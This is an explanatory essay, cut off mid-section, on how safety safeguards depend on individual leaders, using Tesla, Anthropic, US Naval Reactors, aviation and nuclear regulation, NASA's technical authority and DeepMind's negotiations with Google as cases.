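# Key-person dependence in safety-critical organisations

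## What it means for a safeguard to depend on one person

Key-person dependence is the degree to which something in an organisation would fail if one particular person left or changed their mind. The idea comes from business, where investors worry about companies that could not manage without their founder. It also matters for safety in organisations that run reactors, launch crews into space or train advanced AI. These organisations rely on safeguards, meaning any rule, post, team, budget or habit that prevents or limits harm from their work. Some of those safeguards operate only because the person in charge wants them to.

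Suppose an AI company wants to launch a new model on Monday, but its safety team has not finished testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them. The sales staff want to launch on schedule, but the chief executive insists on waiting, and the launch slips by three weeks. Now suppose a second company is in the same position, except that its chief executive also wants to launch on Monday. Nobody there can approve a launch while tests are unfinished, and the chief executive cannot change that rule alone, so the launch also slips by three weeks. An outsider sees no difference between the two companies until the first chief executive retires or reconsiders under pressure from investors.

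Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints a chief executive to run it from day to day. Boards meet a few times a year, and Tesla's met eight times in 2022. Only the board can fire Tesla's chief executive, according to Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles. According to Tesla's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), the booklet that shareholders receive before they vote, directors oversee the major risks while management assesses and mitigates them daily. A safeguard that formally belongs to the board may therefore depend on the chief executive on most working days.

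A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves much to the judgement of whoever does the balancing, so an outsider cannot tell from the legal form alone how much of the safeguard would survive a change of leader.

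### Knowledge and conviction

Most of the literature on key people concerns what they know or can do. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) defines a software project's "bus factor" as the smallest number of engineers whose departure would stall it. *Myth* (2024), a paper on open-source communities, traces the use of an older name, "truck factor", in software engineering to the start of the millennium. The number is often very low. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) estimated it for a sample of software systems and found that it was two or less in 87 of them (65%). The researchers then asked the developers of 67 systems whether the estimates were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly about who the systems' main authors were, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the number.

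The same developers rated documentation as the most effective remedy, followed by an active community and automatic tests. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) also proposes moving people regularly between projects so that nobody hoards essential knowledge. Each move reduces productivity somewhat and annoys the person who moves, but the organisation accepts these many small slowdowns to avoid a rare, fatal failure.

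Boards of large companies face a version of this problem. In *Tesla, JPMorgan, Meta*, MacLellan (2023) defines key-person risk as relying too heavily on one individual to maintain operations and momentum, and repeats three categories that *The Economist* set out in 2018. In some companies one person has too much control, in others only one executive seems talented enough for the job, and a few are so complicated that only one person understands how the parts fit together. Boards respond with succession planning, limits on how many leaders may share a flight, occasionally term limits for the chief executive, and key-person insurance, which typically pays the company if the named person dies or can no longer work.

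The best-documented attempt to make a company face the question publicly took place at Tesla in 2023. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was by then also running Twitter and the rocket company SpaceX. Sumtris ehf, an Icelandic shareholder, proposed that Tesla's board oversee a public report on key-person risk, naming the key people and the steps that would soften their loss. Sumtris pointed to Tesla's own admission that it was "highly dependent on the services of Elon Musk". It also cited a Morgan Stanley report on the 59 chief executives who left S&P 500 companies in 2017, whose companies then underperformed the market by 11% over the following twelve months. It listed a five-step procedure:

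1. identify the key people;
2. document how the company will replace them;
3. spread their knowledge and cross-train successors;
4. manage communication with stakeholders;
5. soften the financial impact of losing them.

The board opposed the idea, arguing that a public list would show competitors whom to poach, expose confidential plans and upset executives left off it, and that directors already worked on succession in private. Shareholders rejected the proposal in an advisory vote on 16 May 2023. Tesla (2023) reported 109.8 million votes for and 1,768.9 million against, or about 6% in favour. At the same meeting, Musk won re-election to the board by about 1,805 million votes to 86 million.

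Investors and engineers both focus on the loss of a person. Electrify News' *2023 Tesla Shareholder Meeting Shared Some Updates* (2023) described the proposal as covering risks from key people's behaviour as well as their loss, but the resolution mentioned only loss. None of the five steps would help if Musk stayed healthy but changed his priorities.

A leader's convictions are harder to pass on than their knowledge. A company can write down how its departing leader judged a risky launch, and the next leader can read every page, understand it fully and still decide otherwise. The safeguard depends on what the leader is willing to give up for safety, as shown by their decisions and not only their statements. That willingness is also harder to trace than expertise. *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022) warns that an algorithm using only code history can overlook a senior engineer who may know more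 about the project than anyone else. A chief executive's convictions can leave even less of a record, because staff who know the chief executive would refuse an early launch never ask for one.

Key-person dependence is already recognised as a business risk at AI companies. After OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the economist Patrick Bolton suggested that the board may have underestimated "key man risk", according to Columbia Business School's *What Happens When a Founder Leaves?* (2023). Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). But a company can keep its revenue and engineers through a change of leader and still lose its safeguards.

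Management of change, a practice in hazardous industries, comes closer to addressing the problem. Organisations assess the safety effects of a change, including a change of people or structure, before making it. When replacing a chief executive, they would ask which safeguards depended on the old one.

### Safeguards that outlast a leader's support

A safeguard is leader-dependent if it operates because the present leader wants it to, and leader-independent if it would still operate under a leader who wanted it gone. The test is what would happen under an opposed leader, so years of smooth operation under a sympathetic chief executive do not settle which kind a company has. An indifferent successor does not settle it either, since they may leave a testing team alone out of habit. A committee that keeps its name but loses its staff is no longer operating as a safeguard.

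Few safeguards depend on one person either entirely or not at all. A rule against launching with unfinished tests depends almost entirely on the chief executive if the chief executive can rewrite it in an afternoon. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change, for example by requiring the consent of someone the chief executive does not appoint. But the chief executive may still be able to get around an entrenched rule with a waiver, which sets a safeguard aside in one case without changing the rule. If the chief executive can grant waivers freely, every launch can go ahead with unfinished tests even though the written rule has not changed.

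A leader who cannot abolish the tests may still weaken them quietly by cutting their resources, for example by halving the team that runs them or giving it four days to do a month's work. Whether this succeeds depends partly on who would find out. A board that hears about testing only from the chief executive will probably learn of the cut late, whereas an outside evaluator with its own access might notice within weeks. Removing a safeguard could also lead to a lawsuit, a lost customer, a public row or the resignation of people the company needs, and these risks may deter even a leader with full formal power.

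Anthropic's ownership shows how a safeguard's dependence on particular people can change over time. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors, while a company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, with the trust taking over once enough founders have left. On that reading, a safeguard at Anthropic could depend heavily on the founders today and much less in ten years. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, a reminder that a safeguard can be durable because it doesn't depend on one leader's wishes and still be a poor safeguard.

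### A simple model of durability

A little arithmetic helps to show which of these things matters most. Let *h* be the chance of a change of leader in a given year, such as the one that Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced at Google DeepMind. Let *d* be the chance that the successor disagrees with the safeguard, *m* the chance that the sitting leader changes their mind, and *r* the chance that an opposed leader can remove it. Then:

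yearly chance of loss = (*h* × *d* + *m*) × *r*

The bracket gives the yearly chance that an opposed leader appears, by succession or by a change of heart, and *r* is the chance that such a leader succeeds in removing the safeguard. Suppose *h* = 0.10, so that a leader lasts ten years on average, with *d* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.03. The bracket is then 0.07. If *r* = 0.8, the yearly chance of losing the safeguard is 5.6%, and its chance of lasting ten years is 0.944¹⁰, or about 56%. If *r* = 0.1, the yearly chance of loss falls to 0.7%, and the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 93%. These numbers are illustrative and are not based on data from real companies.

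| Assumptions | Yearly chance of loss | Survival over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, *r* = 0.8 | 5.6% | 56% |
| Starting case, *r* = 0.1 | 0.7% | 93% |
| Successor half as likely to disagree (*d* = 0.2), *r* = 0.8 | 4.0% | 66% |
| Removal half as likely to succeed (*r* = 0.4) | 2.8% | 75% |
| Leader never leaves (*h* = 0), *r* = 0.8 | 2.4% | 78% |
| Leaders change twice as often (*h* = 0.2), *r* = 0.8 | 8.8% | 40% |
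| Leaders change twice as often (*h* = 0.2), *r* = 0.1 | 1.1% | 90% |

Choosing successors carefully helps, but less than making the safeguard hard to remove, because a lower *d* doesn't reduce the chance that a sitting leader changes their mind. Even if the same leader stays for the whole decade, the chance of losing the safeguard is about one in five. Rotation and term limits, which are remedies for knowledge dependence, spread expertise but also bring in new leaders more often (last two rows). Where a safeguard rests on the leader's convictions, this cuts its chance of survival from 56% to 40%. Where the safeguard is hard to remove, the same turnover lowers that chance by only about three or four percentage points.

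The formula leaves out restoration, although a later leader may bring back what an earlier one abolished. It also treats the years as independent, which overstates survival, especially for the well-protected safeguard. A leader who tries to abolish a safeguard and fails may still be in charge the next year. If such a leader stays for the rest of the decade and tries again every year, with the same one in ten chance of success each time, the well-protected safeguard's ten-year survival drops from 93% to about 77%. For the weakly protected safeguard, it drops from 56% to about 49%. Persistent opponents may also improve their odds by replacing the directors or managers who stood in their way.

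### Three views of where safety should rest

One view is that safety should rest on rules that bind every leader. Such rules can, for instance, give the power to set and waive technical safety requirements, known as technical authority, to people who are not responsible for cost and schedule. Another view is that safety should rest on a trusted leader, who can act in situations that no rule-writer foresaw. A third is that it should rest on the staff and on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work.

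In the model, binding rules lower *r*. Staff also lower it by noticing a retreat and making it difficult, as long as the leader cannot replace them. Trusting a leader means relying on *m* being low, and on *d* being low too if that leader has a say in the succession.

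## The case for safeguards that bind every leader

Supporters of binding safety rules argue that no one can know much about a leader's future. Even a chief executive who stays in the job may tire of arguing for safety or sincerely conclude that the danger was exaggerated, and nobody can check a leader's convictions and guarantee that they will last ten years. A rule is easier to check because an outsider can read it and find out who has the power to change or waive it. On this view, a regulator or the public should count only safeguards that don't depend on the leader when deciding how much danger to accept.

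Rules also help leaders who do care about safety. A chief executive with full discretion has to defend each delay to people who would profit from launching sooner. If a rule takes away the power to approve the launch, those people have less reason to press the chief executive. Leaders who oppose such rules will not adopt them, so an organisation has to bind future leaders while a sympathetic one is still in charge.

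The view goes too far if taken literally, because a safeguard that depends on the leader still prevents harm while it operates. With the 5.6% yearly chance of loss in the model above, it would last about 18 years on average. But reactor fleets and chemical sites run for much longer than that.

### Naval Reactors after Rickover

The US Navy faced the problem of key-person dependence in 1982, when Hyman Rickover retired. Rickover, an engineering officer, had since 1949 run the Naval Reactors programme, which designs and oversees the reactors that drive American submarines and aircraft carriers. Much of his power was personal. He held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, which let him act through either one. When Navy selection boards passed him over for promotion, his allies in Congress intervened, and they later helped to keep him on long past the normal retirement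 age. He interviewed officer candidates himself, often harshly, and turned many away.

By the end of Rickover's tenure, the risks of relying on one man were plain. In 1981 the new submarine *La Jolla* briefly lost control of its depth during a sea trial that Rickover, then 81, was directing in person. Few written rules specified which of his powers a successor would inherit.

President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 as Rickover left, and it took effect on 1 February 1982. Its stated purpose was to preserve the "basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program in the past" (Reagan Library, 1982). Most of its provisions each guard against a particular way of undermining the director.

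| Provision | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| One director heads the units in both the Navy and the Department of Energy | Two heads with conflicting standards |
| The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion | A well-connected generalist who cannot judge the engineering |
| The president must approve the appointment | A quiet appointment by one department |
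| The term is eight years, and the two departments' secretaries must agree to end or extend it | Dismissal by one secretary after an unwelcome decision |
| The director is responsible for reactors from research to disposal, including safety standards | Another office taking over maintenance or radiation control and running it more cheaply |
| The director has a say in who works on reactors and how they train | Commanders filling reactor posts with unsuitable people |
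| An officer serving as director is nominated for the rank of admiral, and any director has direct access to both secretaries | Superiors who filter bad news or ignore it |

The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term, which is as long as a president can normally serve, so a director will often outlast the officials who made the appointment. The term also makes another tenure as long as Rickover's 33 years unlikely. His first six successors served an average of about seven years. A fixed term protects directors from dismissal, but they can still leave early for a promotion. John Richardson, one of the six, left after less than three years because President Obama chose him to lead the whole Navy.

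An executive order alone would have been weak protection, since any later president can revoke one. Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984. In 1999 it created a nuclear security agency within the Department of Energy and moved the programme's civilian half into it, but kept the order in force, according to the U.S. Code. Congress restated the provision in December 2025, and the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps the order's provisions in force "until changed by law". A Navy secretary who wanted to end the director's independence would therefore have to persuade Congress. The 1999 reorganisation is the best evidence that this protection works, because Congress was already restructuring what surrounded the programme and could easily have absorbed it.

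The order restrains the director's superiors much more than it restrains the director. The director sets and enforces the standards for reactor safety, and so could also relax them. Both secretaries serve at the president's pleasure, so a determined president could probably get them to agree on a dismissal. In effect, the order replaced dependence on Rickover with dependence on a post, and limited who may hold that post and who can remove them. This is a large gain if the main threat comes from commanders who want ships at sea, but it offers less protection against a director who stops caring about safety.

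Some of what Rickover did could not be written into an order. The director has a right to concur in the choice of reactor staff, but that right does not give a director Rickover's judgement of who would admit a mistake. His successors kept the personal interviews and the long training, though the order does not require interviews. Rickover also expected officers to question what they were told and to report problems to him directly, and such habits can lapse locally while the formal structure stays intact. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme over cheating in qualification exams, which had gone on for about seven years at a training site in South Carolina.

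The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident aboard ship, under Rickover or since. This record is impressive, but it cannot show whether the order worked. If a rare event has not happened in *n* years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year (at the usual 95% confidence level). That upper limit is one accident every nine years for the 27 years between the first nuclear submarine's first voyage in 1955 and Rickover's retirement, and one every 15 years for the nearly 45 years since. Safety could therefore have improved or worsened a good deal after 1982 without changing the accident count. The record also cannot show whether the order would restrain an unwilling leader, because no director since Rickover has publicly tried to dismantle the programme's safeguards.

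### Required posts and controlled changes

Aviation, nuclear and chemical regulators prescribe certain posts, make a named person answerable, or require the companies they oversee to examine a reorganisation before carrying it out, but they do not choose those companies' leaders.

US airlines must meet a set of requirements about their managers. The basic duty is in the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, part of the government's online text of its regulations. It works as follows:

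1. The airline must employ enough qualified managers and technical staff to ensure the highest degree of safety.
2. It must fill five full-time posts or their equivalents: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a different set if the airline shows that it would be as safe.
3. It must set out the duties and authority of each post in its operating manual, along with the holders' names.
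4. It must tell the FAA within 10 days of any change or vacancy, under a later paragraph of the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations.

A separate set of rules, Part 5, also requires an "accountable executive", who has the final say over the airline's operations and controls the money and staff for them. The executive must sign the safety policy, review safety performance regularly and act when it falls short. Other managers may run the safety system day to day and report to the executive, who remains ultimately responsible.

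An airline's chief executive who finds the director of safety a nuisance cannot abolish the post or leave it empty without the FAA finding out. But they can dismiss the director, appoint someone more obliging and notify the FAA on time. A companion rule requires specific licences or experience for the other four posts but none for the director of safety. The aviation rules therefore protect the post but not the person in it, whereas the Naval Reactors order protects both. Part 5 does not limit the chief executive's power, though it does make it hard for them to claim afterwards that someone else was responsible for safety.

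British nuclear sites operate under a licence with 36 standard conditions. The last of them concerns the organisation itself, and ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains how to check it. In outline:

1. The operator must keep enough money and staff to run the site safely.
2. It records the posts and skills that this takes, in a document known as the nuclear baseline.
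3. Before changing its structure or resources, it grades the change by how much it could affect safety.
4. It writes a justification of the change and, for the more serious grades, submits it to the regulator.
5. The regulator can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs the regulator's consent to resume.

ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes the extra scrutiny given to large reorganisations: strategy papers, an assessment of the whole programme and separate assessments as each part goes ahead. Assessing the whole programme makes it harder for a company to split a deep cut into small ones that each look harmless. Of the three devices, this is the only one that lets an outsider stop a reorganisation before it happens.

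For oil, gas and chemical sites, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) relies more on guidance. A company that follows HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* meets its general legal duties, although some industries have further requirements. In *Why is organisational change an issue?*, HSE advises companies to identify every key task and make sure that someone in the new organisation takes it over, then train and supervise people whose roles have changed. It also advises them to consider having independent experts review the plans. If a chemical plant merges two supervisors' posts, for example, its managers would list everything that both supervisors did, including undocumented jobs, and name who will do each one afterwards. In the same guidance, HSE warns that an organisation can change without being reorganised, as when its workforce ages.

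British regulators can catch a new chief executive who halves the inspection team, because that is a change to resources. They have much weaker grounds to intervene when a chief executive keeps the team but ignores its findings. A change in a sitting leader's priorities involves no new structure, vacancy or budget, so it triggers none of the procedures for reviewing such changes until the leader acts on it.

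### NASA's technical authority

NASA tried to create a Navy-style separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had punctured a wing during launch, and managers had grown used to foam coming off on earlier flights. NASA's safety offices got their money from the programmes they checked, so a programme could limit how much checking it paid for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that "good leadership can direct a culture to adapt", but the board did not want to depend on it. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an earlier commission had found a "silent safety" system at NASA that was short of staff, independence and authority. The board had expected to find a very different system 17 years later, but it did not.

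Its remedy was an independent technical authority. Under the recommendation, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set all technical standards for the shuttle, verify that each flight was ready and have sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which matters because managers who have classed a problem as normal never need to ask for a waiver. In testimony of October 2003, in a Department of Energy transcript, a witness traced the idea partly to the Navy, and especially to SUBSAFE, its programme for keeping submarines watertight. Investigators had seen separate approval of waivers work well there.

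Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, argued for binding rules before Congress. NASA management had recently had to step in to resolve a dispute over whether to send a crew to the International Space Station. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, Gehman did not want to rely on management doing so again a year or so later, "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

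Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, put the recommendation into practice through warrants. The chief engineer issued each warrant to one expert. It covered either a system, such as the orbiter, or a discipline, such as electrical engineering. Warrant holders set technical requirements and ruled on waivers. They charged this work to a common pool of funds at headquarters and could not report to a programme manager. Their authority equalled the programme manager's on questions of human safety, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters. By January 2005 the chief engineer had issued 25 warrants to 18 people, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2005* (2005). NASA had identified about 70 areas that needed a warrant holder and thought the number might reach 150.

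The panel, a group of outside safety experts, gave O'Keefe "a lion's share of the credit" and warned that further progress would depend on the next Administrator's support. The panel also depended on the Administrator. Under a charter that O'Keefe had signed in 2003, the Administrator appointed its members for two years at a time, and the charter would lapse after two years unless the Administrator judged renewal to be in the public interest. Later in 2005, Congress made the panel more independent with a law under which it advises Congress as well as the Administrator.

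Even with O'Keefe's scheme in place, people found ways around the rules. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) describes a review that February at which a senior programme manager remarked that items did not have to be certified to fly and that waivers were available if necessary. Nobody at the table objected. The fuel tank team listed gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said removed the need for any waivers. These observations came from Crippen, William Wegner, who had been Rickover's deputy for many years, and five other members of the group monitoring NASA's recovery. They saw strong personalities avoiding process while senior leaders looked on. Giving one body sole authority over waivers achieves little if a programme can record the same shortfall under another name.

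Michael Griffin succeeded O'Keefe in April 2005 and replaced the warrants about a year later. He wanted to end confusion over who owned which requirements, and to make the existing engineering organisations responsible for them.

| | Columbia board's proposal | O'Keefe's warrants | Griffin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | A separate engineering body | Individual experts | Engineering and safety organisations at NASA's centres |
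| Who can waive a technical safety requirement | Only that body | The warrant holder | The organisation that owns the requirement |
| Source of money | Headquarters | A pool at headquarters | Funds outside the programme |
| Reporting line | Separate from cost and schedule | Chief engineer, then Administrator | Centre directors, then Administrator |

Programme managers gained little from the change. In an April 2006 email, Griffin told NASA executives that a programme manager could not alter the technical requirements for safe operation. Before a flight, the technical authority had to certify that the requirements were good enough, the programme manager had to certify that the programme had met them, and a separate safety office had to confirm it. On most other technical questions, engineers could argue their case, but the programme decided unless the Administrator's office overruled it. Under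 O'Keefe, too, warrant holders had matched a programme manager's authority only on human safety.

Griffin's version looks less independent of the centres. A centre director runs an institution that depends largely on the programmes' work, and an engineer in that director's chain of command has less protection than an expert with a personal mandate from headquarters. The difference was smaller in practice, because many warrant holders had stayed in their old organisations, and the safety panel was already asking in 2005 how they would keep their autonomy there. Griffin's model also had an advantage, since O'Keefe's warrants went to particular people and so created key-person dependence. Overall, NASA mostly changed how the authority's independence from its programmes was arranged, though some of that independence was lost.

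Neither version was independent of the Administrator, because disputes went up to the Administrator's office under both. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the next shuttle until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could take shelter in the space station if debris damaged the shuttle. The shuttle flew safely, and his judgement may have been sound, but the two officials could only advise him.

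O'Keefe had set up the warrants through NASA's own policy documents, so Griffin could drop them without asking Congress, whereas a Navy secretary could not do the same to the director of Naval Reactors. The safety panel's later reports also suggest how closely NASA's safety arrangements followed its leaders. In its *Annual Report for 2007* (2008), it credited Griffin with establishing the new governance model and urged NASA to find ways to "institutionalize and even extend the recent gains" before a change of leadership. Three years earlier it had made much the same plea on behalf of O'Keefe's version. Yet Griffin's arrangement outlasted him, and at least his next three successors kept its main features. One likely reason is that it gave authority to organisations that already existed, so a new Administrator would have had to take it away from them. The 18 warrant holders of early 2005 were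 far easier to displace. (NASA also had researchers build a computer model of how such an authority might weaken over time, which the section on testing safeguards describes.)

### Protecting who decides

The main objection to binding rules is that they may be wrong when they are needed. People often write them after one accident, and the next may have a different cause. NASA committed to all 15 of the Columbia board's return-to-flight recommendations before its engineers had studied what they would involve. Crippen and colleagues thought this may have been a mistake. The board had not weighed its recommendations against the shuttle's other dangers. NASA could have compared the recommendations with its existing list of hardware risks and planned upgrades, and spent the money where it would reduce the total risk most. It could also have reconsidered when national policy then set 2010 as the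 shuttle's retirement date, but it did not.

Rules also become outdated. In 2007, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that parts of NASA's safety requirements for crewed spacecraft were already out of date, while engineers were designing new vehicles to meet them. People can also follow a long rulebook instead of thinking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised shuttle managers and engineers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety".

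Defenders of binding rules can reply that entrenchment can fix who makes a decision, what they must know, where their money comes from and who may remove them, without fixing what they decide. Executive Order 12344 contains no radiation limit, reactor design or testing schedule. Congress entrenched the director's authority but left the engineering open, so directors have approved new generations of reactors under the same order since 1982. Britain's nuclear licence likewise requires "adequate" resources without giving a number. Crippen and colleagues' complaints also fit this distinction, since they wanted NASA to be stricter about its procedures but readier to reconsider its list of repairs. Anyone who writes an AI company's charter or an AI law must also choose whether to fix the content of decisions or only who makes them and under what conditions.

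The reply answers most of the objection, but the outcome still depends on who holds the protected post. A hostile superior can wait for a director's term to end and then choose someone who is qualified and compliant. The experience requirement at Naval Reactors makes this harder by limiting the choice to people largely trained by the programme. That limit also means that a mistaken belief common within the programme may go unchallenged from above.

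Procedures can also fail when somebody decides that a problem falls outside them. NASA's experience with foam suggests that the protected authority should decide which cases it hears, as the Columbia board proposed. An outsider with access to the same data would be a useful check on that power.

Some fixed requirements are probably worth keeping as well. A plain requirement, such as finishing a named test before launch, leaves little to argue about when the rocket is on the pad. The authority could have the power to amend such requirements so that they don't become obsolete, with each amendment taking effect only after, say, 90 days. This would let it correct bad rules while preventing anyone from dropping a good one just before a launch. The drawback is that urgent corrections would also have to wait, unless the authority could tighten a rule immediately and the delay applied only to loosening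 it.

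## The case for relying on a trusted leader

People who prefer to rely on a trusted leader think a committed person with real power protects safety better than a charter or a board, because that person understands the technology and sees each decision as it comes up. Whoever writes a binding rule has to guess which decisions will matter years later, and supporters of a trusted leader expect that guess to be wrong. If an employee who wants to launch early finds a gap in the rules, the chief executive can still refuse.

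Demis Hassabis is the clearest example of someone who holds this view. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and ran it until August 2026. Google bought the company in 2014, and Hassabis came to the view only after spending about four years trying to set up a formal structure that would bind Google. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, tells the story. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Mallaby works, so it probably covers his side of the talks with Google more fully than the company's.

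### DeepMind's attempt to bind Google

Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind in 2014, according to *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, but Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Having two bidders allowed the founders to set conditions on the sale to Google. One barred the use of DeepMind's technology in military and intelligence work, and another required a board to oversee ethics and safety.

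That board met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans, and by the end of the year both were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. The outsiders who understood the technology well enough to oversee DeepMind were also the most likely to want an AI company of their own, and any expert panel on AI may face the same problem.

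The founders then proposed a stronger arrangement, a board of nine with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, each side would need two of the independents to win a vote against the other. Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind but would have lost final authority over how to run it.

To strengthen their position, the founders planned to raise $5 billion and leave if Google refused. Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it, despite the quarrel over OpenAI. But Google owned DeepMind and what it had built, so the founders would have had to start again with whichever colleagues followed them, and without Google's computing power, which was the main reason Hassabis had sold to Google. In 2018 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a summary of the proposed terms, but the deal collapsed before lawyers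 turned it into binding contracts. The talks were over by 2019.

Timing was part of the problem for DeepMind's founders. In 2014 they could have sold to Facebook instead, but a year later they were asking their owner to give up control it had already paid for. They also needed that owner's consent, whereas Congress could impose a structure on the unwilling superiors of the Navy's reactor programme.

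### Why Hassabis gave up on structures

"Safety isn't about governance structures," Hassabis concluded, in Mallaby's account. He had four arguments for this.

Hassabis doubted that such a board would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch" (quoted from the biography in Turner 2026, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Boards meet rarely and rely on managers for information. Even when they act, they may not prevail. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned within days. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind scientist, replies that a leader faces the same crunch with worse incentives, because he or she owns shares, has friends among the other executives and has built a self-image around the company. Turner is right that a crunch tests individuals as well as boards. Hassabis's claim would need evidence that individuals do better, and his own failed negotiation doesn't supply any, because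 it never put a board with real power to the test.

Hassabis also argued that limits set years in advance end up in the wrong places. The 2014 condition is a fair example. Read literally, its ban on all military and intelligence uses would stop DeepMind from helping an army protect its hospitals' computers. In Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis described cyber defence and biosecurity as areas where DeepMind arguably had a moral duty to help. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, made a related argument in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. He argued that the safety community should stop chasing commitments and put more effort into expert oversight and practical research. But the argument against setting limits in advance does not apply to the nine-member board,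 which, like Executive Order 12344, would have fixed who made the decisions but not what they decided.

Hassabis came to believe that the negotiation itself was destroying trust. He had wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would work even if the two sides had no faith in each other. But whenever one side asks for a clause against bad faith, it shows the other that it expects bad faith, and a secret fund for leaving would hardly have reassured Google. Turner quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as deciding to put the energy into "creating real trust" instead. His decision is hard to fault for his own position, because DeepMind depended on Google every day for money and computers, but it is less convincing as a general rule. Navy secretaries and directors of Naval Reactors have worked together under a strict separation of powers for over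 forty years, perhaps because each of them took the job knowing the terms.

Finally, Hassabis wanted a seat "at the table" so that he could help decide safety issues as they arose. This is much less than the general view assumes, which is that a committed person with real power can refuse a launch. Hassabis reported to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and could only try to persuade him. A seat is useful only if the important decisions are made there and the person who holds it still has the same convictions when those decisions come up.

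Suleyman had pushed harder than the other founders for an ethics and safety board, but he reached a similar conclusion about such structures. His change of mind carries some weight because he had wanted them to work and had tried more than one kind of oversight.

### Two panels that Google could dissolve

In 2016 Suleyman, who ran DeepMind's health business, invited a panel of prominent outsiders to review it. The panel had a budget, could commission its own experts and published its findings. In its 2018 report, it asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. Five months later Google announced that it would take over the team behind DeepMind's main hospital app. The panel ended because, DeepMind said, a review body for a British business no longer suited a global one.

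On 26 March 2019, Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders on AI ethics. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members resigned, and Google dissolved the council after nine days, before it had met.

Both cases fit Suleyman's pessimism, but neither panel had the power to bind anyone. Google or DeepMind had created each one voluntarily and could close it at will. The cases are evidence against advisory panels that a leader can close, which supporters of binding rules do not recommend either. The health panel did its job well, since it identified the weakness that led to its closure.

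### The promise on military use

Hassabis's time in charge tests his view better than the talks did, because from 2019 he was working as he thought a safety-minded leader should. The promise to keep DeepMind's work away from armies provides the longest record of how his approach worked in practice.

| Commitment | What it ruled out | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the 2014 sale | Military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | In practice, Google and DeepMind's leaders | Lapsed; by 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces |
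| 2018 public pledge by DeepMind, Hassabis and others | Taking part in or supporting the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons | Each signatory, by ignoring it | Never publicly withdrawn |
| Google's 2018 AI principles | AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms | Google's management | Google removed both exclusions in February 2025 |

The 2014 terms were flawed because, once Google owned DeepMind, the same company was on both sides of the promise and hardly anyone except the founders had a reason to enforce it. Nover reported that in May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. They linked to a report on Google's cloud contract with the Israeli military. Google says its work for Israel is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence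 (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

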